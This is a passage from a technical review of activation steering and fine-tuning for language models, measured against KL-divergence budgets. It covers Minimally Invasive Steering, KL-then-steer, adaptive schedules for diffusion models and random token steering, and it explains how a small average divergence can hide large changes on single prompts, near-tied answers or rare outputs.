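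### Minimally Invasive Steering

The methods so far add one vector everywhere. In Minimally Invasive Steering, Entesari and colleagues look for a separate vector at each position of a response, and they repeat the search for every prompt. In each round, the software samples 16 or 32 responses, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\sum_t u_t^\top\bar F_t\,u_t$$

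where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $\bar F_t$ is the average Fisher matrix at position $t$. The software estimates these matrices from the first round, before there is any steering, and keeps them fixed afterwards. The gradient of the penalty with respect to $u_t$ is then simply $\bar F_tu_t$. The program can calculate it by multiplying with the last layer's weights, without running backwards through the rest of the network.

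The penalty leaves out the effect of each vector on later tokens. In the earlier two-token example, the models differ at the second token only after "great", so making "great" more likely also raises the expected divergence at the second token. The exact gradient of the response's KL includes this effect, but estimates of that gradient from samples are very noisy.

Entesari and colleagues prove that the omitted part is at most a constant times the sum of the squared lengths of the later vectors. Halving every vector halves the penalty's gradient but cuts the limit on this error to a quarter. The other two errors come from using Fisher matrices calculated before steering and from averaging over the original model's text, and they shrink in the same way. So the penalty's gradient points in almost the right direction when steering is weak.

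They tested the method on 500 questions from a set of human preferences, with a small reward model as the scorer. The comparisons were best-of-$n$ sampling and AISP, an earlier method that also adds vectors before the last layer. All three had the same number of responses to choose from, and the table gives the score of the best one found:

| Model | Best-of-$n$ | AISP | Minimally Invasive Steering |
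|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion parameters | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |

On 120 programming problems, the share of tests passed rose from 70.3% with best-of-$n$ to 73.9% for LFM2.5 and from 73.9% to 76.1% for Gemma. The two methods tied at 73.3% for Llama, and the paper counts this tie among the six of seven settings where its method scored highest. On the preference questions, the reward model that guided the search also scored the responses, so those scores don't show whether people would prefer them.

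The more useful result for a KL budget comes from a smaller test, in which the team measured the divergence on 100 prompts with LFM2.5:

| Method | Score | Combined vector length | KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally Invasive Steering | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Penalty on the KL itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
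| Best of 256 | 8.89 | None | Not measured |

Vector length predicted divergence poorly here too. AISP's vectors were 7.7 times as long as those from Minimally Invasive Steering, but its divergence was only 6.4 times as high, whereas squared length alone would predict about 60 times. Without a penalty, the vectors were 1.4 times as long and the divergence was 3.4 times as high, whereas squared length would predict about twice.

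The Fisher penalty achieved a higher score than no penalty with less than a third of the divergence, but 47.5 nats is still not small. Responses were at most 512 tokens long, so this is at least 0.09 nats per token, about three times the 0.031 nats from raising "great" by 0.5 in the three-word example. Choosing the best of 256 responses produces a divergence of at most about 4.5 nats by Mroueh's formula, though the comparison is rough because the 47.5 nats were measured on the original model's text. The name describes the penalty's aim, but a developer with a budget would still have to raise $\lambda$ until the measured divergence fell below the limit. The experiment used one setting for each method, so it doesn't show how the scores would compare at equal divergence.

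### KL-then-steer

An older approach changes the model to suit the vector. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, wanted to make Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model more cautious when users try to trick it into harmful answers. Steering did this, but it also made answers to ordinary questions worse. Their method, KL-then-steer, first trains the model on ordinary questions while random steering vectors are switched on. The training loss is

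$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_v$ is the model in training with vector $v$ added, and $\rho$ is the original model without steering. The model learns to give its original answers despite the vector. Each batch uses one vector, built by contrasting sentences about something unpleasant, such as crime, with sentences about something harmless, such as tennis. The strength is random and can be positive or negative. Some batches have no steering, so that the model also keeps its ordinary behaviour when nobody steers it.

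Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on the trick prompts after such training, which could easily have removed its effect. They attribute this to how different those prompts are from the training questions. If they are right, steering may still have side effects on harmless requests that are also unlike the training questions.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades for quality. A more negative strength means stronger steering:

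| Model | Steering strength | Successful attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning only | 0 | 14.3% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with safety fine-tuning | −0.125 | 13.5% | 6.30 |

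At a strength of −0.5, KL training reduced the side effects of steering. Steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points, while the steered KL-trained model scored only 0.10 below the original's unsteered score. At −0.75, the training helped much less, and the KL-trained model still lost more than a point.

The safety benefit is harder to credit to KL-then-steer. The paper's headline result is a 44% reduction in successful attacks for the version combined with safety fine-tuning, but its table shows a fall from 20.3% to 13.5%, about a third. Safety fine-tuning without steering already reached 14.3%. A different task provides better evidence that the method is useful. When the same trained model was steered with a vector that discourages agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests, it picked suggested answers 45% less often. It was also more accurate than the original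 model steered at the same strength.

The 2026 methods described above mostly leave the weights alone and look for a less disruptive vector. KL-then-steer instead trains the model, which changes it even when steering is off, so a budget check has to compare the trained and steered model with the original. Comparing the trained model with and without its vector would miss the effect of the training. Stickland and colleagues also found that steering the original model only on prompts flagged by a classifier worked about as well as KL-then-steer without a classifier, so a developer may not need to retrain.

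### Where the approximation fails

The half-variance formula can be wrong in either direction when the push is large. In the three-word example, raising "great" by 5 instead of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.97 nats, but the exact divergence is 0.88. Once the probability of "great" reaches 99%, little variance remains, so pushing further adds little to the divergence. Raising "awful" by 5 gives an estimate of 0.12 nats, but the exact divergence is 2.09, because the variance rises as the probability of "awful" goes from 1% to 60%. Underestimates like this are more dangerous because they arise when steering makes an unlikely output common, which is often what the budget is meant to prevent.

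Repeated optimisation makes underestimates more likely. Suppose a search raises "awful" by 0.5 in each of ten rounds. With a Fisher matrix fixed at the start, as in Minimally Invasive Steering, the penalty still estimates the total change at 0.12 nats. A search for the best score after penalties will tend to favour changes that the penalty underestimates. Entesari and colleagues note that their error bounds don't cover errors that build up over many rounds. Recalculating the matrix at each step, as Wang and colleagues do for GPT-2, gives a better estimate for the next step. But adding up the steps can understate the distance from the original model, as with successive rounds of training.

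In long responses, errors at single tokens add up, and the proven bound on the error at each position grows with the number of other steered positions. With steering at earlier layers, a vector added at token 10 also affects the prediction at token 200, because later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. The formula for chain-of-thought compression leaves out this effect because it considers one token's activations at a time. Vectors added just before the last layer avoid the problem, since each one directly affects only the current token's logits.

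It would help to know in advance how far a push can go before such formulas break down. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a test for this. It approximates the change in the model's loss for a push of size $\alpha$ by

$$g\alpha+\tfrac12c\,\alpha^2+\tfrac16m\,\alpha^3$$

where $g$, $c$ and $m$ are the slope, curvature and third derivative along the direction. The push is in the safe range if the second and third terms together are at most some fraction $\tau$ of the first, even when they have the same sign. The edge of that range is

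$$\alpha^*=\frac{\sqrt{9c^2+24\,\tau\,|g|\,|m|}-3|c|}{2|m|}$$

With a slope of 1, a curvature of 4, a third derivative of 6 and a tolerance of one half, $\alpha^*$ is 0.22. A common default is to multiply the vector by 1, which is more than four times too large for the effect to stay roughly proportional to the steering strength.

In the essay's tests on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, the predicted and measured ranges had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. At a multiplier of 1, the effect had stopped being proportional on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. So the formula is a fair guide to where proportionality ends, and common steering strengths are usually past that point.

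The formula is a poor guide to which strength to use. In a test of removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities, the standard fixed strength succeeded, though it was 3 to 54 times the predicted limit. At every tolerance tried, the formula's strength removed less of the knowledge and damaged general ability more. In a test on personality traits, one judging model rated the formula's strength above the strongest fixed multiplier on 37 of 45 prompts, but a smaller judge did so on only 21.

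The quadratic formula can also give a good direction when it no longer estimates the KL divergence accurately. Wang and colleagues built small artificial models in which they could calculate the true lowest-KL direction. Their typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy, yet the direction it gave was almost identical to the true one. A developer can therefore use the Fisher matrix to choose a direction even for fairly strong steering, then adjust the strength until the measured divergence is within the limit.

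## Spreading an intervention evenly or concentrating it

Most steering methods add the same vector at the same strength throughout a response. Some of these additions occur at points where they can't affect the property the developer wants, but they still increase the divergence. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) worked out how much more effect a better schedule can get from the same KL budget.

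The study covered diffusion language models, which typically start with a response made up entirely of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, working on every position at once rather than from left to right. The four models in the study took between 64 and 1,024 steps. Each step depends only on the current text, so by the chain rule, the divergence of the whole process is the sum of the average divergences at each step. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the finished texts can't be larger than this sum. The same algebra works for ordinary language models, with tokens in place of steps.

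### Gain and cost at each step

Let $\alpha_t$ be the steering strength at step $t$. If the pushes are small, each one changes the desired property by about $\alpha_ts_t$, where $s_t$ is the gain per unit of strength. By the Fisher approximation, each one also adds about $\tfrac12c_t\alpha_t^2$ to the divergence, where $c_t$ measures the cost. The total effect $E$ and the total divergence $B$ are then

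$$E=\sum_t\alpha_ts_t,\qquad B=\tfrac12\sum_tc_t\alpha_t^2$$

A little extra strength at step $t$ raises the effect at a rate of $s_t$ and the divergence at a rate of $c_t\alpha_t$. If the ratio of these rates were higher at one step than at another, the developer could move some of the budget to the better step and get more effect for the same total. The best schedule therefore has the same ratio at every step, which means that

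$$\alpha_t\propto\frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

With a budget of $B$, this schedule achieves an effect of $E^*=\sqrt{2B\sum_ts_t^2/c_t}$. A uniform schedule can afford a strength of $\sqrt{2B/\sum_tc_t}$ at every step, so its effect is that strength times $\sum_ts_t$. Dividing one effect by the other and squaring gives the theorem:

$$\left(\frac{E^*}{E_{\text{uniform}}}\right)^2=\frac{\left(\sum_ts_t^2/c_t\right)\left(\sum_tc_t\right)}{\left(\sum_ts_t\right)^2}=1+\mathrm{CV}^2$$

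CV is the coefficient of variation of $s_t/c_t$, its standard deviation divided by its mean, with each step weighted by $c_t$. The second equality holds because the middle expression is the weighted mean of $(s_t/c_t)^2$ divided by the square of the weighted mean of $s_t/c_t$.

Uneven gains alone don't make concentration worthwhile. If one step has twice the gain of another but also adds twice the KL divergence at the same strength, equal strengths are still best. If it has twice the gain but adds four times the KL divergence, it should get half the strength.

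### Ten steps, two of which matter

Suppose a process has ten steps, a change of a given size adds the same KL at each step, and only two steps affect the property, both equally. The ratio $s_t/c_t$ is 1 at those two steps and 0 at the other eight, so its mean is 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.4 and its CV is 2. The squared advantage is 1 + 2² = 5, so concentrating the intervention on those two steps has √5, or about 2.24, times the effect of spreading it evenly at the same KL.

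With a budget of 0.1 nats, a uniform schedule uses 0.01 nats at each of ten steps, while the concentrated one uses 0.05 nats at each of two steps. A developer who doesn't need the extra effect can keep the uniform strength at the two useful steps and turn the intervention off at the others. This has the same effect as the uniform schedule but uses only 0.02 nats, a fifth of the KL.

Using the whole budget at two steps makes each of them diverge five times as much as under the uniform schedule. Pinsker's inequality allows an event's probability at a step to change by up to 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats, and by up to 16 at 0.05 nats. A budget on the total doesn't distinguish the two schedules, so if large changes at single steps matter, the developer needs a separate limit on them.

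The developer may also pick the wrong steps. Zhou and colleagues prove that any schedule achieves the following share of the best possible effect at the same KL:

$$\frac{E}{E^*}=\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_t\alpha_ts_t}{\sqrt{\sum_tc_t\alpha_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_ts_t^2/c_t}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between two lists of numbers, $\alpha_t\sqrt{c_t}$ and $s_t/\sqrt{c_t}$. Matching the best schedule's effect takes $1/\cos^2\theta$ times its KL. Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the angle unchanged, so a developer can choose the shape of a schedule first and its overall strength afterwards. For the ten-step example, the formula gives:

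| Steps steered, at equal strength | Effect at equal KL (all ten steps = 1) | KL for the same effect (best schedule = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The two that matter | 2.24 | 1 |
| The two that matter and two others | 1.58 | 2 |
| One that matters and one other | 1.12 | 4 |
| All ten | 1 | 5 |
| Two that don't matter | 0 | No amount is enough |

Choosing one wrong step out of two removes most of the advantage of concentrating the intervention, and choosing two wrong steps uses the whole budget with no effect. Picking two steps at random gives, on average, less than half the effect of steering all ten. If the developer has narrowed the choice to four steps but can't tell which two matter, it is better to steer all four, which gives 1.58 times the uniform effect, than to pick two of them at random, which gives 1.12 times on average.

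### What the theorem assumes

The formulas for gain and cost hold only for small pushes. Concentrating the intervention on fewer steps makes each push larger, so a concentrated schedule is likely to violate this assumption before a uniform one does. The theorem also assumes that no step has a negative gain and that gains are additive, meaning a push at one step doesn't change the gain from a push at another. In a real model, an early push can determine the subject of a text, so that later pushes have little effect.

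The developer also has to know the gain $s_t$ and the cost $c_t$ at each step. Measuring the gain requires tracing the effect of a push at step $t$ through the rest of the generation, and measuring the cost requires the Fisher calculation for every step. Zhou and colleagues call their analysis idealised and use a substitute for $s_t/c_t$ in their experiments.

### Tests on four diffusion models

The substitute comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some features are active mainly in text about one subject or in one tone. For each of three properties (positive sentiment, sport as the topic, and formal or informal style), the researchers selected 20 features to steer with. They divided the process into eight equal blocks of steps and measured how much the activity of those features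 grew in each block. The adaptive schedule sets the steering strength in each block in proportion to this growth, with a weight of 1 in the block where growth is greatest.

The timing varied a lot. In MDLM (124 million parameters), half of the growth for topic came within the first 2% of the steps, and half of the growth for sentiment came within the first 23%. In DREAM (7 billion parameters), all of the growth came in the last quarter of the steps. The substitute is based on the idea that a model should be easiest to influence while it is forming a property. That is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues say they can't prove it. They also can't rule out cases where growth is high at the steps with the least influence, which would make the adaptive schedule worse than a uniform one.

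They tested strengths from 1 to 20 and, for each schedule, picked the one that gave the most control while the text stayed above a minimum quality. They measured control by how confident a classifier was that the text had the property. For quality they used perplexity, which measures how surprising another language model finds the text, except for LLaDA, where a language model judged fluency from 1 to 5. The table averages the three properties:

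| Model | Control, uniform and adaptive | Quality, uniform and adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124 million parameters | 89.5%, 89.1% | Perplexity 86.3, 59.7 (lower is better) |
| SEDD, 124 million | 97.7%, 89.1% | Perplexity 83.8, 48.9 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 95.0%, 84.8% | Fluency 2.56, 2.97 (higher is better) |
| DREAM, 7 billion | 99.5%, 98.8% | Perplexity 35.8, 20.8 |

The adaptive schedule did less damage on every model, but on SEDD and LLaDA it gave 9 to 10 points less control. The strengths selected for it were often at or near the maximum of 20, so a wider range might have narrowed that gap.

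When the two schedules had the same control, the adaptive one had better quality in 82.2% of comparisons. When they had the same nominal strength, it had equal or better quality in 97.5%. The second result is weak evidence for the adaptive schedule, because its weights never exceed 1 and so it intervenes less at the same nominal strength.

The comparison closest to the theorem's claim is at matched quality, where the adaptive schedule had higher control in only 46.7% of cases. Saturation might explain this, because when both schedules bring the classifier close to 100%, there is little control left to gain, even if one schedule does less damage. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that an adaptive schedule can reach a chosen level of control with less damage, but not that it achieves more control for the same damage. No comparison held KL equal, so none tests the theorem directly.

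Zhou and colleagues also tested a prediction about which properties benefit most. They measured concentration by

$$\eta=N\sum_iw_i^2$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the growth in block $i$ and $N$ is the number of blocks. If all steps had equal costs and growth were proportional to gain, $\eta$ would be the squared advantage in the theorem. It ranged from 1.44 to 5.01, which corresponds to an advantage of between 1.2 and 2.24 times. Within each model, the properties with a higher $\eta$ should gain more quality from the adaptive schedule.

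The predicted order was exactly right for three models and partly right for DREAM. But with only three properties per model, a random order would be exactly right one time in six. Pooling the four models gives a probability of about 0.7% that chance alone would do as well. This result also depends on using perplexity for three models and judged fluency for LLaDA. The table shows the rank correlations under each choice, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order:

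| Quality measure | MDLM | SEDD | LLaDA | DREAM | Probability that chance does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's choice for each model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Judged fluency for all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Perplexity for all | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 20% |

Treating LLaDA differently is justified because strong steering makes it repeat itself, and repetitive text has misleadingly low perplexity. The judge also has problems. It agreed with the consensus of human raters 73% of the time and gave nearly all of the smaller models' steered texts a score close to 2. The evidence for the prediction is suggestive but not strong.

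The choice of quality measure matters here too. The adaptive schedule had significantly better quality than the next best schedule in 22 of 28 combinations of models and properties, but in only 14 when the judge's scores replaced perplexity throughout. On DREAM, it had worse perplexity in three of the four tests that steered several properties together. DREAM's growth was the most concentrated of any model's, so according to the theorem its gains should have been among the largest. One possible explanation is that strong pushes in a short window went beyond the range where the small-push formulas hold.

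Steering at a constant strength only within the window where the property forms also gave better quality than uniform steering, in 66.5% of comparisons at equal control. The adaptive schedule beat this cruder on-off version in 71.5% of comparisons.

The adaptive schedule also had two practical advantages. When Zhou and colleagues used a single strength for all seven steering tasks instead of the best strength for each, the adaptive schedule lost an average of 0.2 to 1.2 points of control, depending on the model, while the uniform schedule lost 1.4 to 9.2. Adaptive steering also had smaller side effects on MDLM, though they were still large. It shifted properties that the researchers weren't steering by up to 33 points, compared with up to 57 for uniform steering.

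### The few tokens that training changes

Training can concentrate an intervention without anyone planning a schedule. In the earlier experiment from *Sparse but Critical*, taking fewer than 4% of tokens from a trained model was enough to raise the original model's mathematics score to the trained model's level. The team ran both models side by side and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position, which is the mean of the two models' KL divergences from the average of their two distributions. When the divergence exceeded 0.03, the program took the next token from the trained model, and otherwise from the original.

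These numbers put a lower limit on the KL divergence that produced the gain. The hybrid's probabilities match the original model's wherever the program uses the original model, so by the chain rule all of its divergence comes from the positions where the program swaps in the trained model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is never more than half the KL divergence in either order, so each swap contributes at least 0.06 nats. The program used the trained model at 75 positions per answer on average, and this changed the token at 38 of them. The total is therefore at least 4.5 nats per answer and may be far higher, so the intervention wasn't small in KL even though it was sparse.

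The same calculation gives a much higher minimum for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Raising accuracy from about 8% to over 44% took 410 swaps per answer at a threshold of 0.08, which implies a KL divergence of at least 66 nats.

*Sparse but Critical* also proves a limit of its own. If the program instead swaps wherever the token-level KL exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{hybrid}\,\|\,\text{trained})\le\varepsilon\times(\text{expected number of tokens not swapped})$$

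With a threshold of 0.001 nats and 950 unswapped tokens, the hybrid is within 0.95 nats of the trained model. This bound can't serve as a KL budget because it doesn't limit how far the hybrid has moved from the original model.

The team also ran the reverse experiment, in which the trained model wrote the answers but took about 5% of its tokens from the original. Accuracy fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so no single token decided the outcome. On the next year's edition of the competition, changing an average of only 13 tokens per answer raised the original model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above the trained model's 12.7%.

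The swapping rule partly explains this. Swapping tokens changes almost nothing where the two models agree, so the gain had to come from where they disagree. The interesting finding is that they disagreed in so few places. The hybrid doesn't remove the need for training, because it needs the trained model to choose both the positions and the tokens.

The formula for the best model under a KL budget, $\pi(y)\propto\rho(y)e^{\lambda r(y)}$, helps explain the sparsity. It multiplies each next token's original probability by the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the original model's continuations from that token, then rescales. Where every plausible token leads to the same average, the probabilities don't change and the step uses no KL. A model that learns from a reward can therefore concentrate its changes on the choices that affect the reward. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but its measured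 changes look similar. Even without a KL penalty, DAPO left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged, while training the same original model to imitate example answers changed many more.

A change that affects fewer positions can be larger at those positions. In a comparison of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, tighter clipping of the training updates left more positions unchanged but produced higher divergence at the positions that changed most. The ten-step example has the same trade-off.

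In one experiment, concentrating the training helped about as much as spreading it more evenly. Giving up to 15% more weight to tokens whose probabilities were already changing quickly raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%, while giving those tokens up to 15% less weight raised it to 44.9%. With three runs of each, the 0.2-point difference gives developers no reason to favour either approach.

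### Steering tokens at random

A developer who doesn't know which tokens matter could randomly choose which ones to steer. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability $p$. They tried to make text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model less toxic, more fearful or sadder.

The small-push theory predicts that steering a random subset of tokens is a poor use of a KL budget. If steering at a given strength has the same effect and adds the same KL at every token, steering a random half of them gives half the effect for half the KL. Steering all of them at half strength gives the same total effect for a quarter of the KL. In general, steering a random fraction $p$ of tokens needs $1/p$ times as much KL as uniform steering for the same effect.

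For toxicity, the effect was more than proportional to the share of tokens steered. On Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction from steering all of them. The effect had probably levelled off by that point, in which case a weaker push on every token might have worked as well. Steered tokens can also influence later ones through the model's activations, so the effect may carry over to tokens that aren't steered. For the two emotions, steering about 70% of the tokens on Llama was needed to achieve over 75% of the full effect, which is close to proportional.

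Random steering overtook a carefully written prompt in five of the six combinations of model and task. The exception was sadness on Gemma, where the prompt did better at every fraction tested. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, with one coin flip deciding whether to steer the whole window. This had less effect than random steering at the same probability. For fear on Llama with $p=0.5$, random steering had about twice the effect of the 32-token window. However, the window method doesn't steer any tokens after the window, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of steering.

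On Gemma, steering less often produced more fluent and less repetitive text. But the main comparison kept the strength fixed, so steering fewer tokens was also a weaker intervention overall. When Eshraghi and colleagues searched for the best strength at each $p$, it tended to rise as $p$ fell. The theory predicts this, since the strength has to rise by a factor of $1/\sqrt p$ to use the same KL. They measured fluency by perplexity and repetition rather than KL. There is little reason to prefer random steering until someone compares it with weaker uniform steering at equal KL.

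### Matching the strength to the input

The theorem also applies across prompts, with each prompt's gain and divergence weighted by how often the prompt occurs. Suppose one prompt in ten needs steering, and a given effect requires the same divergence on every prompt. Steering every response at 0.02 nats gives an average of 0.02, while steering only the prompts that need it has the same effect on them and gives an average of 0.002. If the developer steers only those prompts but keeps the average at 0.02, the effect on them is √10, or about 3.2, times as large, but each steered response diverges by 0.2 nats, which can't be seen from the average alone.

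The developer needs a way to recognise those prompts, but it can be imperfect. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 17% of all prompts. By the cosine formula, steering only the flagged prompts has 1.9 times the effect of steering every prompt at the same average KL. This fits Stickland and colleagues' finding that steering only flagged prompts worked about as well as retraining the model to tolerate steering.

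The strength of an intervention can also vary by input. Suppose that three prompts need pushes of 0, 1 and 2 to reach the same target, and that divergence grows with the square of the push at the same rate for each. A fixed strength has to be 2 to work on all three, so the total divergence is proportional to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Giving each prompt only the push it needs lowers this by 58%, to 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. The reduction depends on estimating each push correctly, since an estimate that is too low leaves the prompt short of the target.

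### Suppressing an unwanted output

A developer can also concentrate an intervention on particular outputs. Suppose a model gives helpful answers 30% of the time, neutral ones 60% and hostile ones 10%, and the developer wants fewer hostile answers. Training could reward helpful answers or penalise hostile ones. With a budget of 0.005 nats, measured as KL(changed ‖ original), raising only the probability of helpful answers reduces hostile ones to 9.3%. Lowering only the probability of hostile answers reduces them to 7.1%, a fall more than four times as large.

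Promoting helpful answers is a poor way to reduce hostile ones here, because helpful answers gain most of their probability from neutral answers. By the square-root law, the reduction from a small KL budget depends on the intervention's correlation with hostility, which is only −0.22 for promoting helpful answers. Direct suppression has a correlation of −1, so no other intervention reduces hostile answers more for the same KL. Adding a push towards helpful answers would weaken the suppression unless the developer allowed more KL.

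In practice, a developer has to find a direction or training signal that singles out the unwanted outputs. For a small budget, an imperfect one with a correlation of −0.5 would achieve about half the possible reduction, still more than twice what promoting helpful answers achieves in this example.

Removing the hostile answers completely takes only $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, when the changed model is the first argument of the KL divergence. In the reverse order the divergence is infinite, so no finite budget would allow complete removal.

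## How a small divergence can accompany a large change in behaviour

Concentrating an intervention is useful when a developer does it on purpose, but it can also hide a large change in behaviour inside a small total divergence. KL divergence depends only on how far the probabilities moved, not on what the outputs mean or what happens after the model produces them, so a correct figure can still be a poor measure of the footprint.

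### Averages over prompts

A mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from 10 nats on one prompt and zero on the others. The model could then answer that one prompt completely differently.

A developer should therefore report the maximum per-prompt divergence as well as the upper percentiles, because the 99th percentile is still zero when only one prompt in 1,000 has changed. This works only if the test set includes an affected prompt. At that rate, a random test set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none, and a developer needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. The largest of 3,000 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so the prompts with the highest estimates are worth measuring again with new responses.

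The divergence caused by an intervention can vary greatly between prompts. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose a number from 1 to 30. Every answer in that range is valid, so an intervention can shift the model's preference without making its answer wrong. They raised the activation of one neuron by the same amount for 18 wordings of the request and compared the model's probabilities for the thirty numbers with and without the change. The mean KL divergence, with the edited model as the first argument, was 0.0027 nats, but the median was only about 0.000002. Two wordings accounted for 86% of the total.

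They also report an earlier test in which they set the same neuron to zero while the model answered 571 arithmetic problems. The probability of the correct answer moved up or down by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, but it moved by more than 5 points on 3.4% of the problems and by 62 points on one. Many of the most sensitive problems were equations for which the model already gave two answers nearly equal probability.

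An average over the tokens in a response can also hide one large shift. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, therefore defines both the mean and the maximum divergence across token positions for each run. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the same two figures would be useful for KL. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a chosen language, sorts prompts into groups with low, medium and high KL and recalculates the benefit in each group. This shows whether the intervention works in general or only where it disturbs the model most.

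### Near-ties

In Huang and Liu's experiment, the edit also changed the model's answer for one of the two wordings with a large divergence. It lowered the probability of 17 from 59.6% to 49.2% and raised the probability of 15 from 40.4% to 50.7%. The divergence was 0.0219 nats, not far above the minimum of 0.019 nats given by the reversal formula. The software always took the most likely token, so its reply changed from 17 to 15.

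With random sampling, the same edit would change about one reply in ten, rather than every reply. That rate is almost the highest that Pinsker's inequality allows for 0.0219 nats. Whether the edit has a large effect therefore depends on a software setting that the KL figure doesn't reflect.

The other wording with a large divergence had nearly the same value, 0.0206 nats, but its top answer stayed at 23. Huang and Liu also pushed a control neuron by a matched amount on the wording whose answer had changed. The divergence was 0.0020 nats, and the answer stayed at 17.

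The example was picked because the answer had changed, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Only one of the 199 conditions measured changed the top answer. On the example's wording, the model had preferred the answer 17 to 15 by odds of about 1.5 to 1. On each of the other 17 wordings, it favoured one of those two numbers over the other by at least 20 to 1.

Sadeghi and Becker provide broader evidence that close decisions give way more easily. They asked their three models factual questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted reply, and then steered them towards that reply. For each question they had one answer chosen by taking the most likely tokens and five sampled answers. Among questions with no correct answer in the six, they called an error uncertain if at most two of the samples repeated the main answer, and confident if at least four did. The table shows how far steering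 raised the share of "I don't know" replies, in percentage points, with every direction set to the same divergence on neutral text:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies 7.5 to 9 times as much for uncertain errors as for confident ones. A stronger push in a random direction also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. In a small group of questions where the main answer was wrong but a sampled one was right, steering corrected 3% to 11% of the main answers, depending on the model, and random directions corrected 6% to 9%. Sadeghi and Becker interpret these corrections as small pushes on nearly tied answers, not as the model recalling a fact, and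 the random-direction results support this.

A developer whose software always takes the most likely option should therefore report both the KL divergence and the share of prompts on which that option changes. Recording how close the original model was to a tie on important decisions also helps, because a small later intervention could reverse the close ones.

### Rare outputs

The edit that changed 17 to 15 also had a large relative effect on numbers that the model almost never chose. It cut the odds of a first digit of 2 rather than 1 by 46%, more than the 34% cut in the odds of 17 rather than 15. But the model had given numbers beginning with 2 a total probability of only about 3 in 10 million, so this change contributed 0.00000004 nats to the divergence.

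If an output has a small original probability $p$ and its log-odds change by $D$, Huang and Liu show that the divergence is approximately

$$p\,(De^{D}-e^{D}+1)$$

By this formula, making a one-in-a-million output ten times as likely takes about 0.000014 nats, which any practical budget would allow. If a rare output would do serious harm, the developer has to measure its probability directly. For a known output, such as a particular password, the developer can compute the probability of the exact text under both models without sampling millions of responses.

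### Early choices in long responses and agents

Huang and Liu applied their edit at only one position, just before the answer. The edited and unedited runs both produced 1 as the first digit and differed only at the second. Nearly all of the 0.0219 nats came from the second digit, so comparing only the first would have shown almost no divergence.

The edit had a delayed effect because a language model stores intermediate results from earlier positions and reuses them when it predicts later tokens. When Huang and Liu replaced the edited results in two of the model's layers with the unedited ones, the reply went back to 17. A budget check should therefore also cover tokens written after the intervention has ended.

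In a longer response, a single choice can determine everything that follows. Suppose a model advises people whether to repair or replace a machine. The original model starts by recommending repair 60% of the time, and an intervention reduces this to 40%. This change contributes 0.081 nats to the KL divergence. If both models explain a given recommendation in the same way, the rest of the response adds nothing. The divergence then averages only 0.00016 nats per token over 500 tokens, but about a fifth of the responses now argue for the opposite decision throughout.

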